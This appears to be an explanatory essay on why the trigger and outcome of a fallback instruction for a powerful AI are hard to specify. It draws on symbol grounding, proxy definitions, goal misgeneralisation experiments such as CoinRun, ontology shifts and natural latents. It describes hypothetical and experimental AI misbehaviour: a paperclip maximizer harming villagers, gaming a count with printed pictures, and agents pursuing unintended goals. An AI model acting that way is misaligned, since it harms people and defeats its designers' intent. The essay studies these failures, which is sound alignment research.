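# Writing a fallback instruction for a powerful AI: why its trigger and its outcome are hard to specify

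## What would a fallback instruction have to tell an AI?

A fallback instruction is an instruction that is to take over from an AI's main goal when a stated condition holds. Ordinary engineering is full of simple ones: a lift's brakes clamp when the power fails, and a web browser that cannot load a font shows the text in another. The case here is harder. It concerns an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, with a main goal that may turn out to be badly wrong. Suppose a programmer fears that such an AI will convert the planet into something worthless, and adds one line to its code: "if you are about to turn everything into paperclips, make me Lord of the Universe instead". As a program, the line might look like this:

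```
if about_to_turn_everything_into_paperclips():
    make_lord_of_the_universe(me)
```

A computer can't run this instruction yet, though it looks complete to someone who reads English. Nobody has written the two functions or supplied a value for `me`. The programmer has to provide all four parts of the instruction.

- The trigger is the condition under which the fallback applies. Here, the AI is about to turn everything into paperclips.
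- The outcome is the state of the world that the AI should then bring about, in which somebody is Lord of the Universe.
- The person referred to is "me". Some piece of data has to pick out one human being among billions.
- The link is whatever makes the system act on the line. In an ordinary program the computer runs the lines in order, so the link costs nothing. An AI that chooses its actions by searching for the ones that best serve a goal is different, because a line elsewhere in the file may have no effect on the search.

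The paperclips come from a well-known thought experiment about a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. *Paperclip maximizers* (2009), an entry in the LessWrong Wiki, credits the first description to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. In the entry's account, a system of roughly human ability would collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them. It would also improve its own intelligence, since a more capable system gets more paperclips, and would eventually use up the resources that people need to survive. This could happen without anyone being malicious or incompetent. Paperclips suit the example because hardly anyone would build such a machine, and because they don't stir the emotions that curing cancer or winning wars would.

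The contrasting idea is friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI whose goals make its actions good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He left the mechanism open, so a friendly AI need not copy the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out any solution that relies on the AI staying limited or believing something false, since such solutions fail in the long run. His short gloss on friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he added that he had written it for fellow humans and not for an early AI. A program lacks the background understanding that human readers use to work out what those words cover.

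A fallback instruction seems to avoid this problem. A programmer who cannot write down what is good for everybody instead describes one disaster and one alternative that she, at least, would prefer. People were already debating in 2011 whether a fallback could be simpler than a good goal. To make sense of that question, one first has to know what writing such an instruction would involve.

### Goals as numbers

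A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as it can. An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score best by its goal. Since actions seldom have certain results, the usual method is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes that action, and U(o) is the utility of the outcome.

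A hypothetical paperclip maximizer, whose utility is the number of clips, has two possible actions. Running the existing factory yields 1 million clips for certain, an expected utility of 1,000,000. Clearing a village to build a larger plant yields 3 million clips with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, an expected utility of 0.6 × 3,000,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,800,000. The system clears the village because that has the higher expected utility. It has no hostility towards the villagers, but its utility counts only clips, so harm to them doesn't affect the calculation.

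The probabilities in such a sum come from the world model, the AI's internal description of how the world is and how it changes, and the utilities come from the goal. A fallback instruction needs both, because its trigger concerns what the world model predicts and its outcome has to enter the sum as a utility.

Suppose the programmer just saves the sentence about paperclips in a file that the system can open. The calculation doesn't change, so 1.8 million still beats 1 million and the village is still lost. For the sentence to affect what the system does, she could write a second utility function, U_lord, which gives 1 to every future in which she is Lord of the Universe and 0 to every other. She would also need a switch that replaces the clip count with U_lord whenever the trigger function returns "true". After the switch, the system compares the same two actions by her chance of becoming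 Lord of the Universe. If the old factory gives her 2 chances in a million and the new plant gives her 1, the system runs the old factory, however many clips the new plant would make. So a switch can replace the link, at least in a design this simple. But it needs a trigger function that returns "true" at the right moment and a U_lord that gives 1 to the right futures, and no one has written either.

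### Three routes for a goal

A system can get its goal from hand-written code, from training, or from text it reads, and the fallback instruction takes a different form in each case.

With hand-written code, the programmer writes a function that takes a state of the world model and returns a number. She can read every line, and she has to define every concept the function uses.

To train the system, she writes a learning procedure and supplies examples or a reward signal, a number that goes up when the system behaves well. The procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, possibly billions of them, until the behaviour scores highly. The resulting goal is spread over those numbers, so nobody can point to a line that states it. To train in a fallback instruction, she would need practice cases in which the trigger holds and the behaviour that the fallback prescribes scores highly. No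 one has records of a world about to be turned into paperclips, so she would have to stage or simulate these cases.

If she uses text, she types the English sentence into a language model's instructions without defining anything. A language model is a system trained on very large amounts of writing, and its response to the sentence depends on that earlier training.

In working systems, training produces the language model, text directs it towards a task, and ordinary code controls which tools it can use. Hand-written code is still the best place to begin, because the programmer will notice any concept left undefined.

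### Why a name in code carries no meaning

The function name `about_to_turn_everything_into_paperclips` is long and exact, but its English meaning helps only the people who read the code. The computer uses the name just as a label to distinguish the function from other items in the program.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers kept losing sight of this. He called the offending labels "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, reprints the central passage. A researcher who gives the main loop of a program the name UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott's remedy was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding.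 The same treatment turns the fallback instruction into this:

```
if G0034():
    G0035(G0036)
```

A computer would run this version exactly as it would run the original, but a human reader can no longer guess what it is for, because all the apparent meaning was in the spelling.

A program with hopeful names in it can still pass McDermott's test. Renaming everything in a chess program doesn't change how it plays, because the rules of the game and the search for good moves are in the structure of the code. The test shows how much of a program's apparent ability lies in that structure and how much the reader has supplied. So far, the reader has supplied all of the fallback line's apparent ability.

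Adding more facts, such as RULES(LORD, UNIVERSE), does not explain the outcome to the computer, because it only adds more labels. *Truly Part Of You* (Yudkowsky, 2007) retells McDermott's example of a semantic network, an early way of storing knowledge as labelled points joined by labelled links. Such a network might record that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), but the point labelled HAPPINESS has nothing inside it. If STATE-OF-MIND is changed to G1073, the statement, in McDermott's words, "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky replaces every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could work out from that what the programmer meant.

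The word "me" is also hard to specify. Ireson-Paine's review *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which reuses McDermott's title, highlights McDermott's discussion of reference, the relation between an expression and the thing it stands for. One of the cases is "the barn that burned down and was rebuilt". Somebody has to decide whether that is one barn or two, because labelling a data structure BARN doesn't settle it. Similarly, the programmer's `me` might hold a name, a fingerprint record or a user account number. Each identifies her correctly when she writes the line, but they can later identify different people. If `me` holds an account number and a colleague takes over the account, a system that follows the code literally makes the colleague Lord of the Universe.

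McDermott's examples also included GOAL. A variable named `goal` works as a goal only if the search for actions uses it. Mitchell argues that the habit outlived the 1970s. She cites the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who said the "goal" of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was to beat the best human players. She also cites a test called "General Language Understanding Evaluation", on which machines had overtaken people without, in her view, having any general understanding of language. She made that judgment in 2021, but her point about names does not depend on it, because a high score shows an ability to do what the test measures, whatever the test is called.

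### Definitions that lead to more definitions

Each definition the programmer gives brings in new words that also need defining. She could define "Lord of the Universe" as "the person who rules everything", but then she would have to define "rules". If she defined that as "gives commands that others obey", she would have to define "commands" and "obey".

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) described where this leads for symbol systems, in which a machine combines tokens by explicit rules that respond only to the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as being about something, but he calls that interpretation "parasitic" on meanings in human heads. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more characters and never to what any of them means. This is difficult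 but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it by drawing on a language they already know and their experience of the world. He then asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. He thinks this is impossible, and that it is closer to the position of a machine that has only symbols.

Defenders of symbolic AI answered that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and that people who expect to just plug in a camera badly underestimate how hard it is to pick out the objects and events that the symbols refer to. He proposed starting with the senses. Detectors, probably learned ones, would pick out the features that distinguish horses from everything a viewer might confuse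 with a horse. The word "horse" would name what the detector responds to, and more abstract words would be built from words grounded in this way, using statements of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". On this scheme, "paperclip" is a fairly promising word to ground, while "Lord of the Universe" would need a long construction from many simpler concepts.

Harnad wanted to explain how symbols could mean something to the system itself. He drew on John Searle's Chinese Room, the argument that a person could follow rules for answering Chinese questions without understanding any Chinese. A programmer writing a fallback doesn't have to settle whether the machine understands anything. She only needs `G0034` to return "true" when the world is about to become paperclips and "false" otherwise. But that still requires something to pick out paperclips in the world, which is the step Harnad thought people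 underrate.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) treats the difficulty as an engineering problem. He imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and therefore needs a utility function that ranks possible worlds by how much happiness they contain. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and paraphrasing it in other lofty words, such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", does not help her write the code. The definition has to be built from terms the language does provide, and ultimately from mathematical operators and the addresses of individual memory registers, where a computer holds its numbers. He adds that justice, freedom or ecological balance would raise similar issues.

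Some if-then rules are easy to specify to that level. Harnad mentions the thermostat, which one can describe as following the rule "turn on the furnace if the temperature goes below 70 degrees". In code, the trigger is a comparison between a sensor reading and the number 70, and the outcome is the position of a switch. The fallback instruction has the same if-then form, but its trigger is a prediction about the fate of all matter, and its outcome is a political arrangement of unlimited extent.

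In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) counted the belief that ethical terms pose a special problem among the flaws of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, reproduces a passage in which he compares the remark about registers to arguments from the 1960s against machine intelligence, which asked how anything as complicated as intelligence could come out of manipulating registers. The comparison is fair. Everything a computer does comes down to registers, including recognising a face, for which nobody ever wrote a satisfactory definition by hand. If having to reduce everything to primitives ruled out "happiness", it would rule out intelligence too, and Bostrom assumes that somebody will build an intelligent machine.

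The remaining part of Bostrom's argument is about who defines the goal, and when. A capable AI may learn a good internal representation of happiness, or of paperclips, from examples, but a programmer who writes the goal by hand at the start has no such representation to refer to. *Superintelligence 20* lists one design that takes this timing into account, called "motivational scaffolding", in which the machine starts with temporary values and its makers replace them once its concepts are rich enough to express the intended ones. The regress of definitions is therefore an obstacle for people who want to write the definition themselves, but it does not show that no computer could contain one.

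### Defining a paperclip

Even "paperclip", the easiest noun in the sentence, shows how large the obstacle is. A paperclip is a small, familiar, solid object, and hardly anyone has strong feelings about what should count as one. A programmer might try to define it in several ways, but all of them are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what she cares about.

She might begin with a camera and an image detector, and count as a paperclip anything the detector scores above 0.9. This misses clips in closed drawers and clips in the dark. It also counts photographs of clips, and for a system trying to raise the count, printing 500 pictures on a sheet of paper is far easier than making 500 clips. Mitchell notes that image-recognition systems of the kind Mitchell surveyed make mistakes when someone engineers small changes to the input that people cannot see or would consider irrelevant. A pattern engineered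 in this way and taped over the lens might keep registering as a paperclip, even if it looks nothing like one to a person.

So she drops the camera and defines the object itself. A paperclip is now a wire bent into a double loop of certain proportions, so pictures no longer count, but the definition doesn't fix its size. An ordinary clip is about 10 centimetres of thin steel wire weighing roughly half a gram, so a kilogram of steel makes 2,000 of them. Shrinking every dimension by a factor of a thousand cuts the mass by a factor of a billion. The same kilogram then makes 2 trillion clips, each shorter than a human hair is wide and useless for holding paper. If the goal counts the total weight of clips and not their number, the clips can instead be too large, and one the size of a skyscraper counts as much as a warehouse full of ordinary ones.

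A limit on mass would rule out both microscopic and gigantic clips. Suppose the rule requires a double loop weighing between 0.3 and 2 grams. That rule would also exclude the outsize clips that offices keep for thick files, clips that somebody has bent out of shape, and perfectly good triangular clips. Yet it would allow double loops made of wax, ice or soft lead. An optimiser will tend to make the lightest clips allowed, since a kilogram yields about 3,300 clips at 0.3 grams each.

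The cases of wax and ice suggest defining a paperclip by its material and use, as a piece of steel wire that holds sheets of paper together. The material is easier to define. Steel is an alloy of iron with a little carbon, and a physicist could carry the definition down to atoms, though it would exclude plastic and brass clips. The use is harder to define, because "holds sheets of paper together" includes a length of wire wound tightly round a stack of letters and excludes every clip still in its box. If the programmer changes "holds" to "could hold", the system has to work out what would happen in situations that never arise. She also has to define paper. If she keeps "holds", the optimiser must manufacture paper along with the clips, and the trigger of her fallback instruction can never be literally true, because a world in which everything is paperclips has no paper for them to hold.

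She could require all of these tests at once, but each extra condition would exclude some genuine clips along with the false ones. Any one of the definitions would work for a stationery buyer, because nobody is looking for objects that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. An optimiser, however, searches everything the definition allows and picks whatever scores best, so a rare exception the programmer never thought of can become its main product.

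The fallback instruction adds a complication, because the main goal and the trigger may define "paperclip" differently. Suppose one programmer wrote the main goal with the shape rule alone, and another later wrote the trigger with the limit on mass. If the system fills the world with microscopic clips, the number of paperclips has not risen by the trigger's definition, so the fallback never takes effect.

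People cannot give a watertight definition of a paperclip either, but they have learned to recognise one easily without a written rule. This is a good reason to hope that a machine might learn the concept in the same way. The rest of the sentence would still need as much work, and "everything", "about to" and "Lord" have no shape or mass on which to base a definition.

### Having the concept and acting on it

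Suppose someone solved these problems and gave the AI a flawless test for the trigger and a flawless description of the outcome. The programmer could still leave the test in a part of the code that the search for actions never uses. The world model would then correctly predict that everything is about to become paperclips, and the AI would still choose its actions by clip count. The opposite failure is just as possible. An AI can follow its switch exactly even though the switch's trigger function misclassifies photographs as clips.

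A system may therefore have the right concept without acting on it. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short answers, explains this using David Hume's 1739 observation that there is a gap between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. A world model consists of statements about what is, which might include the fact that the programmer would much rather become Lord of the Universe than see the world turned into paperclips. A utility function that counts clips gives that fact no weight, however accurately the system represents it. The contributor adds that an extremely powerful agent will probably get what it wants, so it matters a great deal to the programmer whether the system acts on the right concept.

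Which of the two questions is harder can depend on how the AI is built. In hand-written code, the harder part is defining the concept. Once she has done that, a switch like the one above can tie the concept to the choice of actions. With a language model, getting the system to act on the concept may be harder. The model may explain the sentence about paperclips better than its author could, but she would still need separate evidence that it would do what the sentence says.

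## Can the AI learn the concept, and does it survive a change in its picture of the world?

The programmer could avoid Bostrom's regress of definitions by training the machine on examples. She could collect photographs, label each one "paperclip" or "not a paperclip", and train a network until its answers agree with her labels. Soares (2015) similarly notes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a programmer can train a system to recognise cats in video, although writing the test by hand is difficult if not impossible.

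Her labels cover only the photographs she collected. The fallback instruction is for a world that nobody has photographed, so she needs the network to answer as she would there too.

### Many concepts fit the same examples

In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the possible concepts to show how little the labels determine which one an AI learns. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is any way of sorting all those images into "yes" and "no", there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

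The same count is easier to follow with tiny images. Three black-or-white pixels can form 8 images, and there are 2^8 = 256 ways to sort them into paperclips and other things. If the programmer labels five of the images, 2^3 = 8 of the 256 ways match all her labels. Each unlabelled image is a paperclip in exactly four of those eight, so the machine can't classify the remaining images from the labels alone. To classify them, the learning procedure has to favour some concepts over others before it receives any examples. Researchers call this preference the procedure's inductive bias.

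Yudkowsky illustrates the risk with a story about the US Army that he never managed to trace to a source. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second 100 photographs were a weak test because they had the same accidental pattern as the first 100.

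The essay was a reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 he had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then making the result the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that any superintelligence would have better recognisers than humans do, and that a molecular smiley face would not fool them.

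Yudkowsky replied that making an AI better at recognising things doesn't settle what it should recognise. Suppose the training set holds smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits those examples, and so does a rule that leaves them out. Hibbard leaves them out because he knows what he wants the AI to do. Somebody sorting artworks might count the Mona Lisa as smiling, though she is only paint. Yudkowsky calls "smile", as Hibbard uses it, an "unnatural category", meaning that its boundary depends on people's values and shifts with their purposes. He also mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support was publicly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine how to judge her case, because nobody would have needed the relevant considerations to label them.

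The microscopic paperclip is the same kind of case. Every clip in the programmer's photographs came from an office, so the photographs fit both a rule that counts a double loop too small to see as a paperclip and a rule that doesn't.

The counting argument is incomplete, however. Taken alone, it would imply that no child could learn the word "dog" from a few dogs, and children do. Whether the machine learns the intended concept depends on whether its inductive bias resembles the programmer's and how far the new cases are from the old ones. Yudkowsky himself said the problem was solvable but no small patch would fix it.

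### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Programmers can use labels to teach a system to classify, but to teach it to act they often use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training strengthens the behaviour that led to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) set out to show that such a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal the reward was meant to teach.

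Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. A program generated a wide variety of training levels, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin.

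The agent's behaviour could have come from either of two wrong goals, moving right or reaching the end wall. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the same system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Over 950 images, that estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Even in this small game, the system had learned two different stand-ins for the coin, with one part favouring movement to the right and the other favouring the end wall.

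In a maze variant, the agent trained on a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its training had given it no reason to favour either colour or shape. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, including those it had no chest for.

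A possible remedy is to vary the coin's position in some training levels. In the same experiments, agents went after the coin far more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of those levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned the right goal even though the coin was always on the right in its training levels. It kept learning in levels where the coin was placed elsewhere, without any reward information from them.

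These were small networks playing games several years ago, so the results are little evidence of how often a current system would fail. But the remedy would still depend on knowing which feature is misleading. The researchers already knew it was the coin's position, so they varied that. A programmer who stages catastrophes to train a fallback doesn't know which features of her staging will differ from a real catastrophe. If every staged catastrophe begins in a factory, the system may learn to react to factories rather than to catastrophes.

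Soares suggests that the system should find such gaps itself and ask about them, but he shows that this is also hard. A system with labelled examples of human happiness and suffering might ask its operators about wind patterns one week and elevation the next. It might not ask whether happy-looking figures need brains until long after the operators had lost interest. People see at once that brains matter more than wind, but the labels don't contain that information.

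### When the atoms disappear

Even if training gives the system a concept that matches the programmer's in every case she can think of, the concept still has to refer to something in the system's world model, and a capable system will revise that model as it learns. A world model's ontology is the kinds of things it is built from, such as objects, atoms or learned features. A goal written in terms of one ontology may have no meaning in the next. Soares calls the resulting task ontology identification and uses diamonds as an example.

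Diamond is a good test because, unlike "paperclip", it seems to have an exact definition. In Soares's example, programmers want a system to produce diamond. In their physics, atoms are basic objects, so they score each outcome by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. They inspect the system's first world model to see how it represents atoms, then write a tool that finds atoms in that model.

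The system then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons but doesn't include atoms as basic objects, so the tool finds no carbon. The system keeps working. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives nuclear physics a probability of 0.9999 and the old physics 0.0001. If the old physics were true, running a diamond press would produce 1,000 units of diamond, and searching for hidden basic atoms would lead to 5,000. Under nuclear physics, both actions score 0 because the tool finds no diamond to count.

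EU(press) = 0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1

EU(hunt) = 0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5

So the system hunts for atoms that it considers almost certainly absent. The most probable theory no longer has any influence on its choice.

A person would say that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by a carbon atom. Soares thinks a system might reach the same conclusion if it kept its training data and worked out again what the labels referred to each time its model improved. He calls this approach promising but not yet possible to formalise. He also suspects that it needs a better theory of world models with several levels, since people describe most of their goals in terms of objects such as tables and trees, well above the level of atoms.

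### De Blanc's method for moving a goal

Soares credits de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) with identifying the problem. De Blanc also offered a first solution and worked it out in full for a very small world, so we can see exactly what it does.

He considers only simple world models, each with a fixed list of hidden states. At every step the system takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action, a table T gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

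The system has a utility for every state in its old model but none for the states in its new model. The method fills in the missing utilities as follows.

1. Look for a map φ that translates each state of the new model into states of the old one. The translation can be uncertain, so φ may assign a new state half to one old state and half to another.
2. Look for a second map ψ in the opposite direction. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.)
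3. Require each model to imitate the other. For every action, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model directly. The same should hold the other way round.
4. Require the translated states to give nearly the same sensor readings.
5. Measure every mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another, and search for the φ and ψ that make the total as small as possible.
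6. Give each new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by φ.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 ask for

T_new ≈ ψ T_old φ and T_old ≈ φ T_new ψ

A_new ≈ A_old φ and A_old ≈ A_new ψ

where the operations run from right to left. Step 6 is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r)

where s is a state of the new model, r runs over the states of the old one, and φ(r | s) is the share of s that the map assigns to r.

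De Blanc's example is a corridor. In the old model it has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It gets utility 1 for standing at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best run gave this map:

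| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The program wasn't told which squares were the ends, but it could identify them because no other square produces the same sensor readings. Matching the middle squares is less certain. If the old utilities of squares 2 and 3 had been 10 and 20, the new middle square would have received about 15, a compromise the programmer never chose.

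De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said he meant to open the subject rather than close it. The method covers only models with a finite list of states, and its search becomes impractical when there are many. The search can also settle on a poor map, so he ran it ten times. He left open what to do when the sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when quantities vary continuously. The blog post *What's a good ontology?* (2015) takes the result to mean that a small change of ontology should yield a nearly equivalent utility function. Adding one square to a corridor is such a change, but replacing atoms with nuclei and electrons is much larger.

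The method has another weakness, which a faster computer would not fix. It matches states by what they predict and has no input for what the programmer cares about. Suppose the old model has a single state for "drawer full of paperclips", and the new one has two, one for a drawer of real clips and one for a drawer of convincing fakes. If both match the old state equally well, both inherit its utility. The programmer would want to tell them apart, but she wrote utilities only for the old model, which had one state for both.

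### Writing the goal for a model that doesn't exist yet

Hibbard, whose smile detector Yudkowsky had attacked, later proposed letting the system learn its world model first and attaching the goal afterwards. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), the programmer provides a specification, which can be a text description, a set of pictures, a recording or a table of numbers. A matching procedure then searches the learned model for the part that fits the specification, and the utility function applies to that part.

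Written out, the utility of a history h of actions and observations is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where q is the learned model, z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q is the utility function after the matching procedure has attached it to q. The system scores what its model says is probably happening, not what its sensors show.

This deals with the printed pictures that fooled the camera-based count of clips, because the system's model represents them as pictures. Hibbard's toy example has three on-off variables, and the agent sees two of them. Those two usually run through a repeating sequence of seven steps, which two variables could not produce by themselves, so the agent infers a third. Its goal, which Hibbard wrote before the agent learned anything, is to match "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent could overwrite its own observations,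 but it doesn't, because one of the variables breaks the pattern at random 1% of the time. If the agent stopped watching, it would make worse guesses, so it would expect a lower score.

This is a real improvement for the fallback instruction. The programmer could specify "me" by her name, address, photographs and voice together, and the system would have to find the person they fit. But Hibbard acknowledges that he assumes the matching procedure and doesn't supply it. His specification works because exactly one variable in the toy world is unobserved. If there were none, or two, it would not identify a definite variable, and he says the agent might then fail or keep learning to try to find a match. A failed match is a particular problem for a trigger. If the trigger function finds nothing in the model that fits "paperclip" and returns "false", the fallback never applies, and from outside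 this looks the same as a world without danger.

### Values that refer to a person's own picture of the world

De Blanc starts from an old model inside the machine, where programmers can read every state, but a programmer's wishes refer to a model in her head. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this makes it hard even to say what an AI should learn when it learns someone's values.

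The argument uses latent variables, which a model infers but never observes directly. A person's eyes take in light, and the brain infers trees, cars and other people's happiness from it. People care about how these inferred things really are, not just about their own estimates of them. For example, someone whose friend has been missing for ten years wants the friend to be well, even if no news ever comes.

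A system that treats a person's estimates as her values can badly misjudge what she wants. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds by looking at pictures of them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. Most of the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world about as high as the others. They give a low rank only to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI concludes that they want genocides kept out of the news.

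An AI can't always aim at the real state of the things people value, because some of those things may not exist. If a woman wants the ghosts in her house to be happy, and there are no ghosts, no fact about the house settles whether she has got what she wants. If the AI plans with her model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but its own, better model may not include the things she cares about. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to find out what in the world, if anything, a person's latent variables (the parts of her model that she doesn't observe directly) correspond to, and to say what "correspond" means.

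Watching what she does won't answer this, because her choices don't affect most of the people whose happiness she cares about. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

A commenter on Wentworth's post, who had written about the same problem, replied that the AI shouldn't impose a solution from outside. People already have experience of valuing something and then finding out that it doesn't exist. The commenter thought the AI should learn how people would want to handle such discoveries, along with what they value. This makes sense for the ghosts, but it gives the AI one more concept to learn from limited evidence, and that concept is less definite than a paperclip.

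### Concepts that different minds might share

Wentworth thought some pointers might work. An alien with a very different picture of the world could still notice that trees resemble one another and that it can learn about one by examining another. The pattern is in the forest, so any good predictor has a reason to learn it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will tend to form many of the same concepts because the world itself has that structure. Wentworth discussed it at length in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). If the hypothesis is right, the learner's inductive bias will often agree with the programmer's, and Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts matters much less.

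In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalized part of this idea. They consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that a model uses to explain them. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once you know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that you can determine Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

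Suppose the machine uses either steel or brass for a whole batch of paperclips, and two boxes are filled from the same batch. Anyone can tell the metal by opening either box, so redundancy holds. Once the metal is known, the scratches on the clips in one box give no information about the scratches in the other, so mediation holds too. The metal is therefore a natural latent over the two boxes. The number of scratched clips in the first box is not a natural latent, because nobody can work it out from the second box. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where any sizeable portion has nearly the same temperature and, once that temperature is known, distant portions are nearly independent.

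Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, and Bob's can otherwise be anything. Alice wants to be sure that the value of her variable can be worked out from the value of Bob's. By the theorem, she can be sure of this if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

Mediation means that Bob's variable captures everything X₁ and X₂ share. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ share Alice's variable, so Bob's variable must contain it. For the "only then" half, Bob can choose either X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Alice's variable has to be recoverable whichever he picks, so it must be readable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

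The result also holds when there are small errors, which matters because real cases are never exact. In one example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches usually have the same majority side, except when the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell measure the disagreement at about 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Their theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

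For the fallback instruction, the programmer is Alice and the AI is Bob. Her concept can be recovered from the AI's variables, however strange its ontology, if three conditions hold: the concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, she and the AI make the same predictions about those parts, and the AI's variables account for everything that links them. The concept of carbon may well qualify, since any two lumps of diamond show the same element. This approach is more promising than matching states one at a time.

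The guarantee has limits, and Wentworth and Lorell state most of them. Natural latents don't exist everywhere. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't supply it, so the agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The conditions also don't settle borderline cases. Two boxes of office clips share a metal and a shape, but that doesn't decide whether a microscopic double loop is a paperclip, because the answer depends on what the programmer wants clips for. "Lord of the Universe" is an even worse candidate than "paperclip" because nobody has ever held the position, so there are no instances to compare.

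### Do trained networks end up with the same concepts?

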